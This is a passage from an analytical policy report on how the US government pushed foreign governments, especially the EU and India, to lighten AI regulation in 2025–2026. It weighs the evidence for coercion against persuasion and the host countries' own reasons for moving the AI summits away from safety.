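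*US government strongly criticizes EU code of practice for AI models* (Bertuzzi and Whitford, 2025) reported on 25 April that the Mission objected to adopting the code in its current form and had also sent the letter to several European governments. Four days later, *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that Washington had sent the Commission a démarche, a formal approach from one government to another, asking it to pause implementation of the AI Act itself, or at least to fix the code. In an accompanying commentary, US officials asked for a more flexible and less prescriptive code that stayed closer to the Act. They also wanted better protection for trade secrets and a clearer account of how the code related to EU copyright law.

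The reported passages of the letter rely on argument. The Mission wrote that "several elements in the code are not found in the AI Act," according to Haeck (2025) in *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*, and it appealed to the Commission's own new emphasis on innovation. Volpicelli, Stolton and Nardelli reported in *Trump administration pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, citing an unnamed source, that Washington had offered to make its technology experts available for further explanation. Neither article reported a penalty for refusing, although the second uses the word "pressures" in its title. On that evidence, the letter was an attempt at persuasion, though an unusually direct one about another government's unfinished rules.

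Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, confirmed that the Commission had received the letter. The US Mission and the White House did not immediately respond to Bloomberg's questions. Much of the letter was familiar to Brussels, because Meta, Google and their lobby groups had been making the same complaints for months. In February Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, had called the code "unworkable and infeasible" and said the company would make sure the administration understood its experience in Europe. Critics can reasonably describe the letter as corporate lobbying backed by a government.

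Whether the letter achieved anything is less clear. The Commission missed its 2 May deadline for the final code, and observers gave different reasons. Haeck stressed the lobbying, including Washington's. An EU official quoted by Euronews (2025) attributed the delay to requests for a longer consultation, while the technology lobby CCIA blamed months of debate about proposals outside the Act's scope. In March, before the letter, the drafters had already removed "large-scale discrimination" from the list of risks that companies must manage, over the objections of lawmakers including Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act. Benifei said the code must not be "designed primarily to make AI model providers happy".

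The Commission did not grant the larger request. It received the final code on 10 July 2025 and ruled out "stopping the clock" on the Act, according to the law firm King & Spalding (2025). But in 2026 EU governments and lawmakers agreed to delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems until December 2027, after businesses complained about red tape, according to a Reuters excerpt republished by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

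### Pledges of "pro-innovation" regulation

Washington has also asked governments to sign pledges about how they will regulate AI. On 20 February 2026 India joined Pax Silica and, as an addendum, signed a joint statement on AI with the United States. According to ANI, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the initiative, wrote that both countries had promised to "adopt and mainstream regulatory regimes that advance technological innovation and promote investment".

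Four months later the 35 governments that the State Department would list in its draft letter signed a similar text. They promised, more loosely, to "support the adoption of policies and frameworks" with the same two aims, and to champion "a pro-growth regulatory environment". The *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, gives the full wording. The signatories did not promise to repeal or avoid any rule, and a government with strict testing requirements could say that these help "secure and trusted" AI to spread. The news service MLex's summary, in *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), therefore goes further than the text in describing a commitment to pro-growth policies "over strict regulations".

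These published documents show what Washington wanted. Helberg explained the June text openly, saying that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". But the documents do not show how Washington obtained the signatures. If US officials made India's pledge a condition of entry to Pax Silica, that conditional offer counts as pressure. The shared date is consistent with such an offer, but equally consistent with two governments wanting the same thing and using one ceremony to announce it.

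In June 2026 a senior State Department official said Washington rejected global AI frameworks but was still talking to allies about coordinating on some harms, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

### Threats over platforms, taxes and data

The most explicit US threats concern digital taxes and platform laws rather than AI laws. On 25 August 2025 Trump wrote on Truth Social that digital taxes and laws on digital services and digital markets were "all designed to harm, or discriminate against, American Technology". He warned of "subsequent additional tariffs" on countries that did not remove them. *How US Officials Are Pressuring Europe Over Its Platform Regulations* (Lima-Strong and Jahangir, 2025) quotes the post in a survey of American tactics. The threat fits the definition of economic coercion in the EU's Anti-Coercion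 Instrument, which covers a foreign government's threat to restrict trade or investment in order to make the EU or a member state adopt, change or drop a particular measure.

Threats like this have worked at least once. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, a levy on the revenue of large technology companies. Two days later Canada said it would rescind the tax.

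The administration objected mainly to two European laws. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to remove illegal content, and the Digital Markets Act restrains the market power of the largest ones. Lima-Strong and Jahangir report that during the 2025 tariff talks US officials repeatedly asked European leaders to soften the Digital Services Act or stop enforcing it. European negotiators called the act a "red line", and the framework agreement of late July left it out. A week later, on 4 August, Secretary of State Marco Rubio signed a cable ordering diplomats in Europe to build opposition to the act, according to the Reuters report in The Star's *Exclusive-Rubio orders US diplomats to launch lobbying blitz against Europe's tech law* (2025). He said it imposed "undue" limits on free expression and costs on American companies. Reuters did not report any penalty attached to the lobbying.

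The joint trade statement that followed on 21 August did contain digital clauses. Both sides promised to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which telecoms companies wanted to charge large internet firms. The EU also said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips, but the statement included no promise to change the AI Act.

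Some of the pressure targeted individuals and companies. In May 2025 Rubio announced visa restrictions for foreigners responsible for "censorship of protected expression in the United States". The announcement did not name the Digital Services Act, though Lima-Strong and Jahangir thought it likely to affect the people who enforce it. In August two unnamed sources told Reuters that the administration was considering sanctions on officials responsible for enforcing the act. The same month Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson warned more than a dozen technology companies that censoring Americans to satisfy foreign rules could break US law. Companies that obeyed the act to avoid European penalties might then face penalties in the US. The European Commission called the censorship allegations "completely unfounded".

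The dispute over data is more closely related to AI. On 18 February 2026 Rubio signed a cable telling diplomats to "counter unnecessarily burdensome regulations, such as data localization mandates", which require companies to store a country's data inside that country. He argued that such laws raise costs and cybersecurity risks, help governments to censor, and would "limit Artificial Intelligence (AI) and cloud services". He cited the EU's General Data Protection Regulation of 2018 as an example of excessive restriction. *U.S. orders diplomats to fight data sovereignty initiatives* (CP24, 2026) carried a report by Reuters, which saw the cable. The State Department did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

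Rubio also asked the diplomats to promote an international forum on privacy rules that the United States had set up with Japan, Canada and others in 2022. The reported passages contain no threat, but Bert Hubert, a Dutch cloud computing expert who once sat on a board overseeing his country's intelligence services, said Washington was "demanding that Europeans disregard their own data privacy regulations". The timing was awkward for the United States because its delegation in New Delhi was offering allies "sovereign AI technologies" that same week, according to the White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026).

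Data laws constrain AI companies, which need personal data to build and run some of their services. But these laws also apply to banks and shops, and many are older than the current AI industry. The cable shows that Washington opposes data rules partly for the sake of AI, which is different from opposing rules on AI itself.

The table grades the main approaches. "Leaked" means that reporters saw the document or obtained its contents.

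| Target | Approach | Demand | Cost or reward | Evidence | US explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI rules | Letter and démarche to Brussels, April 2025 | Pause the AI Act or fix the code | None reported; offer of US experts | Leaked document; named Commission spokesman confirmed receipt | The code goes beyond the Act and burdens innovation |
| AI rules | Joint statement with India, February 2026 | Pledge of pro-innovation regulation | India joined Pax Silica the same day; no known condition | Named official, Helberg | Lighter rules help builders and start-ups |
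| AI rules | Statement by 35 governments, June 2026 | Similar pledge, more loosely worded | Partnership on AI; no known condition | Published document | Opportunity should come before restriction |
| Platforms | Visa policy, May 2025 | Stop "censorship" of Americans | Loss of US visas | Named official, Rubio | Protecting free speech |
| Platforms | Cable to posts in Europe, August 2025 | Oppose the Digital Services Act | None reported | Leaked document | Free speech and costs to US companies |
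| Platforms and taxes | Trump's post, August 2025 | Remove digital taxes and laws | Additional tariffs | Published statement | The laws discriminate against US companies |
| Data | Cable to diplomats, February 2026 | Oppose data localisation | None reported | Leaked document | Costs, security, AI services and civil liberties |
| Ties with China | Cable to all posts, April 2026 | Heed warnings about Chinese AI companies | None reported | Leaked document | Chinese companies are stealing US technology |
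| Ties with China | Draft letter to 35 governments, August 2026 | Stay out of China's organisation | Exclusion from Pax Silica | Leaked draft and unnamed official; no confirmation that it was sent | Partners cannot have it both ways |

### Whether a threat over one law affects another

None of these approaches attached a specific penalty to a specific AI law, so critics who see pressure on AI rules have to argue from the threats over other laws. Their argument is plausible, because a government can come to expect a penalty by watching what happens to others. When the American letter about the code reached Brussels in April 2025, the Commission was also trying to avert new US tariffs, and its officials already knew that Washington connected technology rules with trade.

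The US government can also cut off foreign users of American AI at short notice. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for "any foreign national", The National reported. According to Anthropic, the department cited a risk that the models could fall into the wrong hands. The order gave other countries a reason to take seriously any hint that they could lose access, though it was not pressure in the sense used here, because no foreign government could have escaped it by changing its laws.

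Puzder has hinted at this in public. In April 2026 he said that Washington would love Europe as a partner against China, but that Europeans would need American data centres and hardware and must "stop punishing the companies that are trying to bring those things to you". AFP noted in *US envoy warns EU won't win AI race 'bringing others down'* (2026), published in The Star, that the EU had fined US companies billions of euros under its competition and online content rules. TechSpot reported that he said on CNBC that Europe needed the American "AI hardware stack" and that "you can't overregulate".

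Puzder's remark can be read as a warning that companies may leave a market where regulators keep fining them, which Washington does not control, or as a threat, since Washington decides which countries may buy advanced American chips. He did not say that it would deny Europe chips. His main complaint also seems to have been about fines on platforms. If so, he was using access to AI as an incentive to change other rules, which is almost the reverse of the charge that Washington uses trade to stop AI regulation. Still, a European official could reasonably have taken "overregulate" to include the AI Act.

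Puzder has been blunter on subjects other than AI. In an early interview as ambassador, he told the *Financial Times* that the EU would have to change its platform rules to "maintain good relations" if they penalised American companies, according to heise online's *Trump's EU ambassador demands change to EU rules*. In October 2026 the US ambassador warned of consequences if Brussels restricted SpaceX's access to European radio frequencies, according to 15min's *FT*, a Lithuanian report citing the same newspaper.

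There are two objections to treating the threats over platforms as evidence about AI rules. The first is that almost any American request would then count as pressure rather than argument, because the United States is always powerful and is usually in some trade dispute. The second is that European leaders did not behave as if they had no choice. After the threats of summer 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen told the European Parliament that "we set our own standards, we set our own regulations", according to GMF's *Beyond "US Innovates, Europe Regulates"*. But a defiant speech is easy to make, and a government under pressure has good reason to deny giving in to it.

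A further difficulty is that Trump and Rubio publicly announced tariffs and visa restrictions over platform laws, so it is unclear why they would have hidden similar threats over AI. In May 2025 Haeck observed that the administration had opposed the EU's AI rules less publicly than its social media and competition laws, though its position behind the scenes was strong. The administration may have made its threats over AI privately, or it may have cared less about the AI rules and settled for a letter.

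## The case that Washington has argued its view and left others free to choose

Defenders of US policy say that Washington has openly opposed global governance of AI, given its reasons, and offered American technology to countries that want it. They argue that a government that disagrees loses only the benefits that lighter rules would have brought. Their case relies mainly on speeches by Vice President JD Vance in Paris in February 2025, White House Office of Science and Technology Policy director Michael Kratsios in New Delhi a year later, and Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg in Washington in June 2026.

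### What the three officials argued

Vance warned leaders and company executives that "excessive regulation" could cripple the AI industry (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*). He said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety (Nover, 2025, *JD Vance preaches innovation above all*), and hoped that a "deregulatory flavor" would enter the summit's conversations (CIO Dive). But he did not reject international rules altogether, and asked for international regimes that "foster the creation of AI technology rather than strangle it" (eWeek).

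By February 2026 the position had hardened. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, Kratsios (2026) said, "We totally reject global governance of AI," and gave the fullest version of the argument. He said that AI can make countries much richer, but only if people adopt it, and that policies built around "speculative risks" hinder adoption. He argued that international bodies make this worse by putting bureaucracies in control, and that each country should govern AI for itself because countries have different needs. He also said that a country that wants control over its AI will gain it sooner by adopting the best technology on sale, which he said was American, than by trying to build everything at home.

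Helberg said some governments believed in "digital sovereignty", the idea that a country should build and control every layer of its technology. He proposed "innovation sovereignty" instead, the ability "to contribute to tomorrow's breakthroughs", according to the IANS report in Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026). In an essay published two days earlier, he had argued that countries building everything themselves would spend enormous sums copying what already exists, according to the summary in Decode39's *America's new tech doctrine is built around allies*.

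### Do heavy rules hold AI back?

Kratsios compared AI to nuclear power, which he said had promised abundance for decades but was "abandoned and left unrealized". He added that a focus on safety protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries from participating fully in the AI economy.

Alexandra Reeve Givens, head of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, argued the opposite after Vance's speech. Companies and agencies already use AI to help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public service, and she said the stakes were "too high to shrug off the risks". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, countered that Europe's approach had held back its AI industry and investment. Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025) quotes both.

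Thierer's claim is plausible, but the AI Act can't be the main evidence for it. The Act's first prohibitions took effect nine days before Vance spoke, when European developers were already well behind American ones. Older laws are better candidates, and eWeek reports that Vance singled out the Digital Services Act and the General Data Protection Regulation. Even for those laws, Europe's smaller venture capital market and more expensive electricity make it hard to say how much of the gap regulation caused.

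Kratsios also conceded that frameworks to protect the public interest were "necessary" to earn trust in AI. He named lack of trust and uncertainty about the rules as the two main limits on AI adoption in the United States. The administration wanted a national framework to protect children, intellectual property and workers, among other things, and preferred to update each sector's existing rules rather than write general ones. A government that regulated AI in hiring could cite him in support. He and Reeve Givens therefore disagree about which rules a country needs, and a general warning against "excessive" regulation does little to settle that.

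### Are international bodies a danger?

US officials have two worries about international bodies, bureaucracy and China. Kratsios said the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments, kept up "a general atmosphere of fear", and that centralising power in the name of safety made "tyrannical control" more likely. At the June event, Deputy Secretary of State Christopher Landau urged partners to "dispel the myth of AI global governance" developing in the UN and in China's new AI organisation, Prokerala reported.

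One objection is that these bodies have very little power to capture. On the day Kratsios spoke, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced that a new UN expert panel on AI had been formed, according to TheNigeriaLawyer. The panel assesses evidence and cannot make rules. Many of the risks also cross borders. Helberg himself said that Washington had managed the release of its most advanced models carefully so that "friends and partners around the world" would not be attacked, The National reported. Good domestic rules alone can't protect a country from such attacks.

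A defender can reply that international bodies tend to acquire powers over time, and that governments can cooperate on real dangers without creating an institution. This is a reasonable argument for keeping such bodies weak but a less convincing one for rejecting them entirely, and Washington has itself been more flexible than that. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) took the US signature in New Delhi as a sign that Washington may support voluntary cooperation while opposing formal governance structures.

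### Should each country decide alone?

Kratsios told his audience that countries should not join international efforts that are "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". By this reasoning, an agreement is useless unless it binds its members, and if it does, they lose the right to decide.

Both halves are open to challenge. States give up some freedom in every trade treaty, and most regard signing one as a use of their sovereignty. A small country acting alone is also unlikely to get a large AI company to disclose how it tests its models, whereas the EU's 27 members together can. Kratsios could answer that a small country in a bloc may be outvoted and end up with rules it didn't want, as happens in the EU. That risk is a good reason for a country to think carefully before joining, but it can still decide for itself whether to join.

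The United States signed a non-binding agreement in New Delhi at the same summit and has since promoted several others, so Washington evidently thinks such agreements achieve something.

### Do partners gain from American technology?

The US position on self-sufficiency has good independent support. A report by Brookings and the Centre for European Policy Studies found that controlling every layer of AI is out of reach for most countries. But it recommended "managed interdependence", which includes spreading purchases among several suppliers, whereas Kratsios was recommending one supplier. He told delegates that American companies could build large, independent AI infrastructure in their countries, and summed up the offer as "They build it; it's yours".

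The June order that cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models casts doubt on that promise. A State Department representative told The National that American dominance and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". That explains Washington's reasoning but does little to reassure foreign customers.

A better reply is that the order affected a service run by an American company. A data centre inside the country, running an open model its engineers had already downloaded, would have kept working. The US offer is therefore strongest for infrastructure and open models. It is weaker for the most capable American models, which companies mostly sell as a service, and for future chip supplies, which need US export permission.

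Some of the disagreement is about the meaning of "AI sovereignty", a term Stanford CISAC called "politically potent but analytically ambiguous" in its summary of a June 2026 workshop with the Carnegie Endowment. CISAC also described Washington's chance to shape how AI spreads as narrow and probably shrinking. If that is right, foreign buyers will gain alternatives, and the United States will find it harder to pressure them.

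### What Washington offers, and on what terms

The published terms of the four main American offers do not require a country to give up an AI law, though none of the offers is simply open to everyone.

The American AI Exports Program is the most commercial example. In *Remarks by Director Kratsios at the APEC Digital and AI Ministerial Meeting*, Kratsios (2025) told a group of Pacific economies, including China, that "American AI is open for business." In New Delhi he added a National Champions Initiative, under which the Commerce Department includes a partner country's own AI companies in the package the country buys. He also added volunteer engineers from the Peace Corps, and finance from several US agencies and a new World Bank fund. Neither Kratsios nor the White House mentioned any requirement about the buyer's AI laws. In his July 2025 order creating the programme, Trump did tell the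 State Department to help partner countries develop "pro-innovation" regulation, so lighter rules are one of the programme's aims, though not a stated condition of sale.

Pax Silica, the supply-chain group launched in December 2025, had 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan by mid-2026, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. In the *Pax Silica Declaration*, members support cooperation on minerals, chips, energy and AI models, reducing "excessive dependencies", and protecting sensitive technologies. They promise nothing about how they will regulate AI. In return for this support, the declaration offers an "endeavor" to give "trusted partners" access to the full range of AI technology, but it does not define a trusted partner. Bean notes that critics have called the membership inconsistent because it leaves out Canada and Mexico.

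Pax Silica's membership is evidence against a hidden condition on AI rules. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) reports that the Commission signed for the EU on 25 June 2026. The AI Act was in force at the time. South Korea, another member, has had a general AI law in effect since January 2026. If Washington had reserved membership for countries without such laws, it would have kept both out.

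Helberg has nonetheless described the group as having a regulatory purpose. According to New India Abroad's *US pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*, he said in February 2026 that it would promote a "pro-innovation, pro-adoption approach to AI policy" and that Washington would oppose foreign censorship and heavy regulation that reach beyond a country's own borders. The only known draft membership condition, in the State Department's leaked letter to 35 governments, concerns China's organisation.

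Those governments had signed the Declaration on AI Opportunity, formally titled a joint statement, in June. According to the text published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they supported "pro-innovation regulation" and said they would explore exporting AI technology together, encourage cross-border venture capital, and expand access to computing power. They set no penalty for passing a strict law.

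The United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and Britain signed the newest agreement, the San Francisco Declaration of November 2026 (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). They promised to do more to protect AI technology that would give hostile actors a military or intelligence advantage if stolen or illegally transferred (박, 2026, *미국, 中 견제용 'AI 공급망 보호' 협정 동맹국들과 체결*, a Korean report based on the *Financial Times*). They will also identify sensitive technologies and infrastructure and share information about where supply chains need more suppliers (InternetUA, 2026, *Дев’ять країн підписали угоду про захист технологій ШІ від Китаю*). Five working groups will coordinate this, and the agreement imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement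 on AI security*).

Helberg expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign a week later. On 25 November the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily still counted only nine partners. Its article *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) accused them of building "an exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain. The group does exclude China and other perceived rivals, but none of the reported terms affects a member's freedom to regulate AI.

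| Offer | Participants | What it involves | Condition on AI rules | Other limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Exports Program, from 2025 | Countries that buy American packages | Chips, data centres, models, finance, technical help | None published; lighter rules are an aim | US export controls |
| Pax Silica, from December 2025 | 24 countries, the EU and Taiwan by mid-2026 | Supply-chain and investment cooperation | None in the declaration | Undefined "trusted partners"; a draft letter would bar members of China's organisation |
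| Declaration on AI Opportunity, June 2026 | 35 governments | Joint exports, research, investment | Non-binding support for "pro-innovation regulation" | None stated |
| San Francisco Declaration, November 2026 | The United States and nine partners | Protecting sensitive technology; five working groups | None reported | Signatories all belong to Pax Silica |

Countries that stay out of these arrangements may not have lost much so far, which supports the defenders' case. Bean found that by the summer Pax Silica had produced few tangible results and no clear public-private partnerships.

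### A free choice with a recommended answer

Kratsios told reporters in New Delhi that "every country will want to chart their own AI destiny," according to NBC News' *India's AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos*. In his speech, he spoke of "sovereign policies within your borders, under your control". He and his colleagues have also urged every country to choose light regulation.

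These positions are compatible as long as Washington accepts a country's choice of strict rules. People often give someone strong advice about a decision while defending their right to make it. Kratsios's offer to help buyers keep sensitive data at home can also be reconciled with Rubio's cable against data localisation laws, since a customer's decision to store data locally differs from a law that forces everyone to do it.

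Other statements are harder to reconcile with a free choice. In Paris, Vance said that America "cannot and will not accept" foreign governments "tightening the screws" on US technology companies. In April 2026, Helberg told Europeans that the United States was "not willing to be politely silent". Nextgov's *State official to EU* (2026) summed up the speech in its headline as "Work with us on tech policy or fall behind a generation". Before a G20 meeting of technology ministers in September, a White House official told Reuters that Washington would "press member countries not to set up new regulatory organizations" for AI (Curi, 2026, *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*).

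No one named a penalty in these remarks. Helberg's warning is as ambiguous as Ambassador Puzder's remark about overregulation. It could mean that Europe would fall behind because of its own rules, or because the United States withheld chips and models.

A defender could say that Vance and Helberg were objecting to laws that reach beyond a country's borders, since the EU's rules apply to American companies. On this view, a country's right to govern itself doesn't include governing other countries' firms. But the EU applies the AI Act to foreign developers because they sell or operate in Europe, and the United States also requires imported cars to meet American safety standards. American export controls reach further, covering some chips made abroad with American technology. This objection can't justify much of the US position unless Washington is willing to accept the same limit on its own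 laws.

### Disagreements inside the administration

Statements by different officials may not reflect a single policy. Curi reported that the Commerce Department and Kratsios's office were competing for influence over AI policy at the September meeting in Chapel Hill, North Carolina. Kratsios ran the first day, with Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis appearing by video. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was to host the second, and pointedly said he had invited only guests who would come in person. One source dismissed Kratsios's office as "thinkers" without Commerce's regulatory powers. A White House spokesperson called the account "fake news", and Kratsios told reporters, "We're one team."

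Much of this was rivalry over status, and nobody involved was defending global governance. White House and State Department officials have consistently opposed new international bodies since early 2026, so it is fair to attribute that position to the United States.

The administration's view of national regulation is much less settled. By early September the White House had finished a framework for reviewing some advanced models before release but had not published it, according to Curi. Officials were also debating a regulator modelled on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. David Sacks, an outside adviser to Trump, told the G20 ministers that he opposed any new regulator. Later that month Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted this stance even with that of China's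 leader, Xi Jinping. In October the Associated Press, in CP24's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026), summed up the White House position on regulating AI as "don't do it".

A foreign government that required a review of advanced models before release could therefore say it was following a plan drawn up in the White House, while another could cite Trump to justify doing nothing.

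The divisions also affect what Washington can promise. In New Delhi, Kratsios praised Trump for repealing the Biden administration's "diffusion framework", which had put countries such as India in a second tier for buying advanced chips. But the Commerce Department controls chip exports, and in September the administration had still not agreed on a replacement.

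## The case that other governments weakened the texts for their own reasons

Many of the changes that critics blame on the United States suited the summits' host governments. France and India both wanted investment and high attendance, and many of the poorer countries they invited cared more about access to AI than about the dangers of the most advanced models. On this view, the texts would have moved from safety towards growth whoever had won the 2024 US election.

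The dates allow a partial test of whether US pressure weakened the texts. If a host dropped a theme before 20 January 2025, the Trump administration cannot have caused the change, though the host may have been anticipating Trump's return. Biden's officials had supported the safety agenda at Bletchley and in Seoul, so a government that wanted to please the United States in 2024 had reason to keep it.

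### Why France replaced "safety" with "action"

France had taken "safety" out of its summit's name by the middle of 2024. *Introduction to French AI Policy* (2024), a post written around that summer's snap election by someone working with the French government on AI, already uses the name "AI Action Summit" and lists security and safety as one of five themes. The French Ministry of Higher Education and Research (2024) published its own list in November, in which the corresponding theme was "Trust in AI".

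Anne Bouverot, the president's special envoy for the summit, explained the new name in July on the Washington AI Network podcast (2024). She said the word "safety" tended to focus people on risks and stop them "being on the front foot". She also thought that after two summits governments should stop adding voluntary commitments and show results. She asked what a discussion of frontier models would mean to ordinary citizens, compared with AI that helps to detect cancer. Bouverot was in Washington to meet US officials, and said she did not know how the election would turn out.

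She had recently co-chaired a government commission whose members were more worried about France's economy than about dangerous AI. In *AI: Our Ambition for France* (2024), published in March, the commission rejected "horror scenarios" and wrote that today's systems would not end humanity. It took cyberattacks and disinformation more seriously, but it mainly feared that France would fall behind. Investors were putting 20 times as much money into AI in the United States as in France. President Emmanuel Macron made the same point in May, calling AI "an existential battle" on which Europe's ability to create wealth would depend, according to Euronews' *Macron announces new investments in tech* (2024).

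French officials also distrusted America's reasons for stressing safety. Biden's executive order required US cloud companies to report when foreigners used their computers to train powerful models. Pouget (2024) writes in *France's AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* that the French commission saw this as an attempt to slow foreign competitors, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination. Pouget concludes that France developed its message of openness and innovation at least partly to oppose the American and British treatment of AI as a security problem. If so, France dropped the safety theme partly to resist Washington.

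None of this explains the Paris statement's weak language on governance. The same commission that dismissed the horror scenarios wanted France to use the summit to found a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and their auditing, but the statement includes neither the organization nor the standards. The government may have abandoned the idea early, or never adopted it, since by July 2024 Bouverot was talking about technical standards and published test results. But the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* still listed effective global governance among the summit's aims in February 2025, and negotiators weakened a sentence on the subject in the last days before publication. American influence could therefore have played a part in weakening the language on governance, though not in the change of name.

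### The €109 billion

Macron used the summit to announce €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The total included a planned €20 billion from the Canadian investment company Brookfield and up to €50 billion in financing from the United Arab Emirates, according to Firstpost's *President Macron reveals private sector investment of 109 billion euros*, a Reuters report. The Japan Times (2025) remarked that the announcements could have been mistaken for "Choose France", his annual investor conference. Macron also promoted France's nuclear electricity to data centre builders. DW reported that he contrasted "plug, baby, plug" in France with Trump's slogan, "drill, baby, drill".

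France's search for investors affected the negotiations as well as the speeches. Britain had limited Bletchley to 100 people from about 30 countries, while France invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* judged that the larger gathering made agreement much harder but helped France attract money and interest. A host that chooses a larger summit should expect a vaguer text, even if every government negotiates in good faith.

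Most of the known investment came from outside the United States, so France is unlikely to have softened its summit mainly to win American investors. France still needed American chips and capital. Neuillé (2025), in *From Safety To Action*, described a government trying to stay attractive to US investors while building up Mistral, the country's leading AI developer, as an alternative to American companies. Concern for Mistral had already led France to seek looser rules in the EU's AI Act in 2023, together with Germany and Italy.

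### India's search for access, investment and signatures

India's priorities also predate Trump's return. In March 2024 its government told companies to get permission before releasing untested AI models, then withdrew the requirement within weeks after start-ups and investors objected. That month the cabinet also approved the IndiaAI Mission, a national programme whose largest budget item was shared computing power. India then co-chaired the Paris summit and took part in all five of its working groups, so it had helped shape the agenda it inherited.

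Abhishek Singh, who runs the IndiaAI Mission and helped to organise the New Delhi summit, gave three aims for it in Transformer's *India's AI summit is trying to do too much*. Countries would discuss how to use AI to empower people and promote innovation, India would present itself as "the service provider for AI for the whole world", and poorer countries would get better access to computing power, data and algorithms. He said that the safety of frontier models was still up for discussion, but that "the conversations have moved on from Bletchley Park" and the worst had not happened.

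Skills and development were a large part of the summit programme. Singh and colleagues report that the summit highlighted uses of AI in farming, health care and education, and that its working groups produced frameworks for training workers and for including neglected communities. They describe this as a deliberate move away from who builds the most capable model.

India also wanted a long list of endorsers. On the Friday of the summit, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the Paris statement had about 60 signatories and that India had passed 70 and expected to pass 80. Foreign ministers were still discussing the text with his government, according to Deccan Herald's *All major countries signed India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). A host that measures success by signatures has reason to remove any sentence that a group of countries might refuse, whether or not the United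 States is one of them. But Vaishnaw also stressed that "all the major countries" had signed, so the American signature clearly mattered to him beyond adding one to the total.

The investment drive was even larger than in Paris. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Vaishnaw expected more than $200 billion of investment in AI and advanced technology within two years. Indian companies promised the most, including $110 billion over seven years from Reliance and $100 billion by 2035 from Adani. American companies offered less money, but they also offered technology that India could not easily replace. OpenAI agreed to become the first customer of a data centre business run by the Indian IT company TCS, AMD expanded its partnership with TCS, and Nvidia joined a venture to build what its Indian partner called the country's largest AI factory.

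India's own reasons are hard to separate from its dependence on the United States. The government aimed to have 100,000 graphics processors, the chips that run AI, by the end of 2026, and American companies design most of the advanced ones. India also joined Pax Silica during the summit. An Indian negotiator could have cut a sentence to stay on good terms with the United States, even if American officials had not threatened India or asked for the change.

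IAPS's *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* found that the Indian and American governments still meant different things by AI sovereignty. Indian leaders meant building the country's own capabilities from the ground up, while Kratsios meant owning and running American technology. Macron sided with India at the summit, praising both India and Europe for choosing independence.

### Which changes came before Trump

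| Change | Earliest dated evidence | Could the Trump administration have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| Innovation and inclusivity join safety as summit goals | Seoul, May 2024 | No |
| France replaces "safety" with "action" and makes safety one of five themes | Mid-2024 | No |
| The French theme becomes "trust" | November 2024 | Only if France anticipated its policy |
| France drops the proposed World AI Organization, if it ever adopted it | Unknown; between March 2024 and February 2025 | Unclear |
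| Negotiators weaken the Paris sentence on mapping AI governance | After 7 February 2025 | Possibly |
| The New Delhi text omits "safety" and "risk" | February 2026 | Possibly, though India already had other priorities |

The early changes to the summits' agenda are the best evidence for this view. By the end of 2024, France had widened the agenda and made catastrophic risk less central to it. The later changes were to the final wording, which governments negotiated after Trump had taken office. A host that no longer cared much about a theme would probably have given way more easily when Washington objected to it, so US pressure and the host's own priorities could both explain the wording of the same sentence.

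### What poorer countries wanted from inclusion

Bouverot said that when she travelled to prepare the Paris summit, she heard a "very loud and clear message" that people wanted access to computing power and data, and training in how to use AI for their own countries' needs. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how far many of these countries are from being able to build AI themselves. Training a leading model may cost $1 billion by 2027. Almost half of the world's data centres are in the United States. Only 37% of people in Africa use the internet, compared with 67% worldwide. Universities in poorer countries often lack computers and specialist teachers, and many of the researchers they train leave for better-paid jobs abroad.

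Language is a related problem. The best models may work badly for a health service whose patients speak a language that is rare online, because developers trained the models mainly on text from richer countries. The companies at New Delhi promised to improve their testing in neglected languages and cultural settings. Better testing would reveal more of the failures, but fixing them also requires funding and people to collect recordings and texts in those languages.

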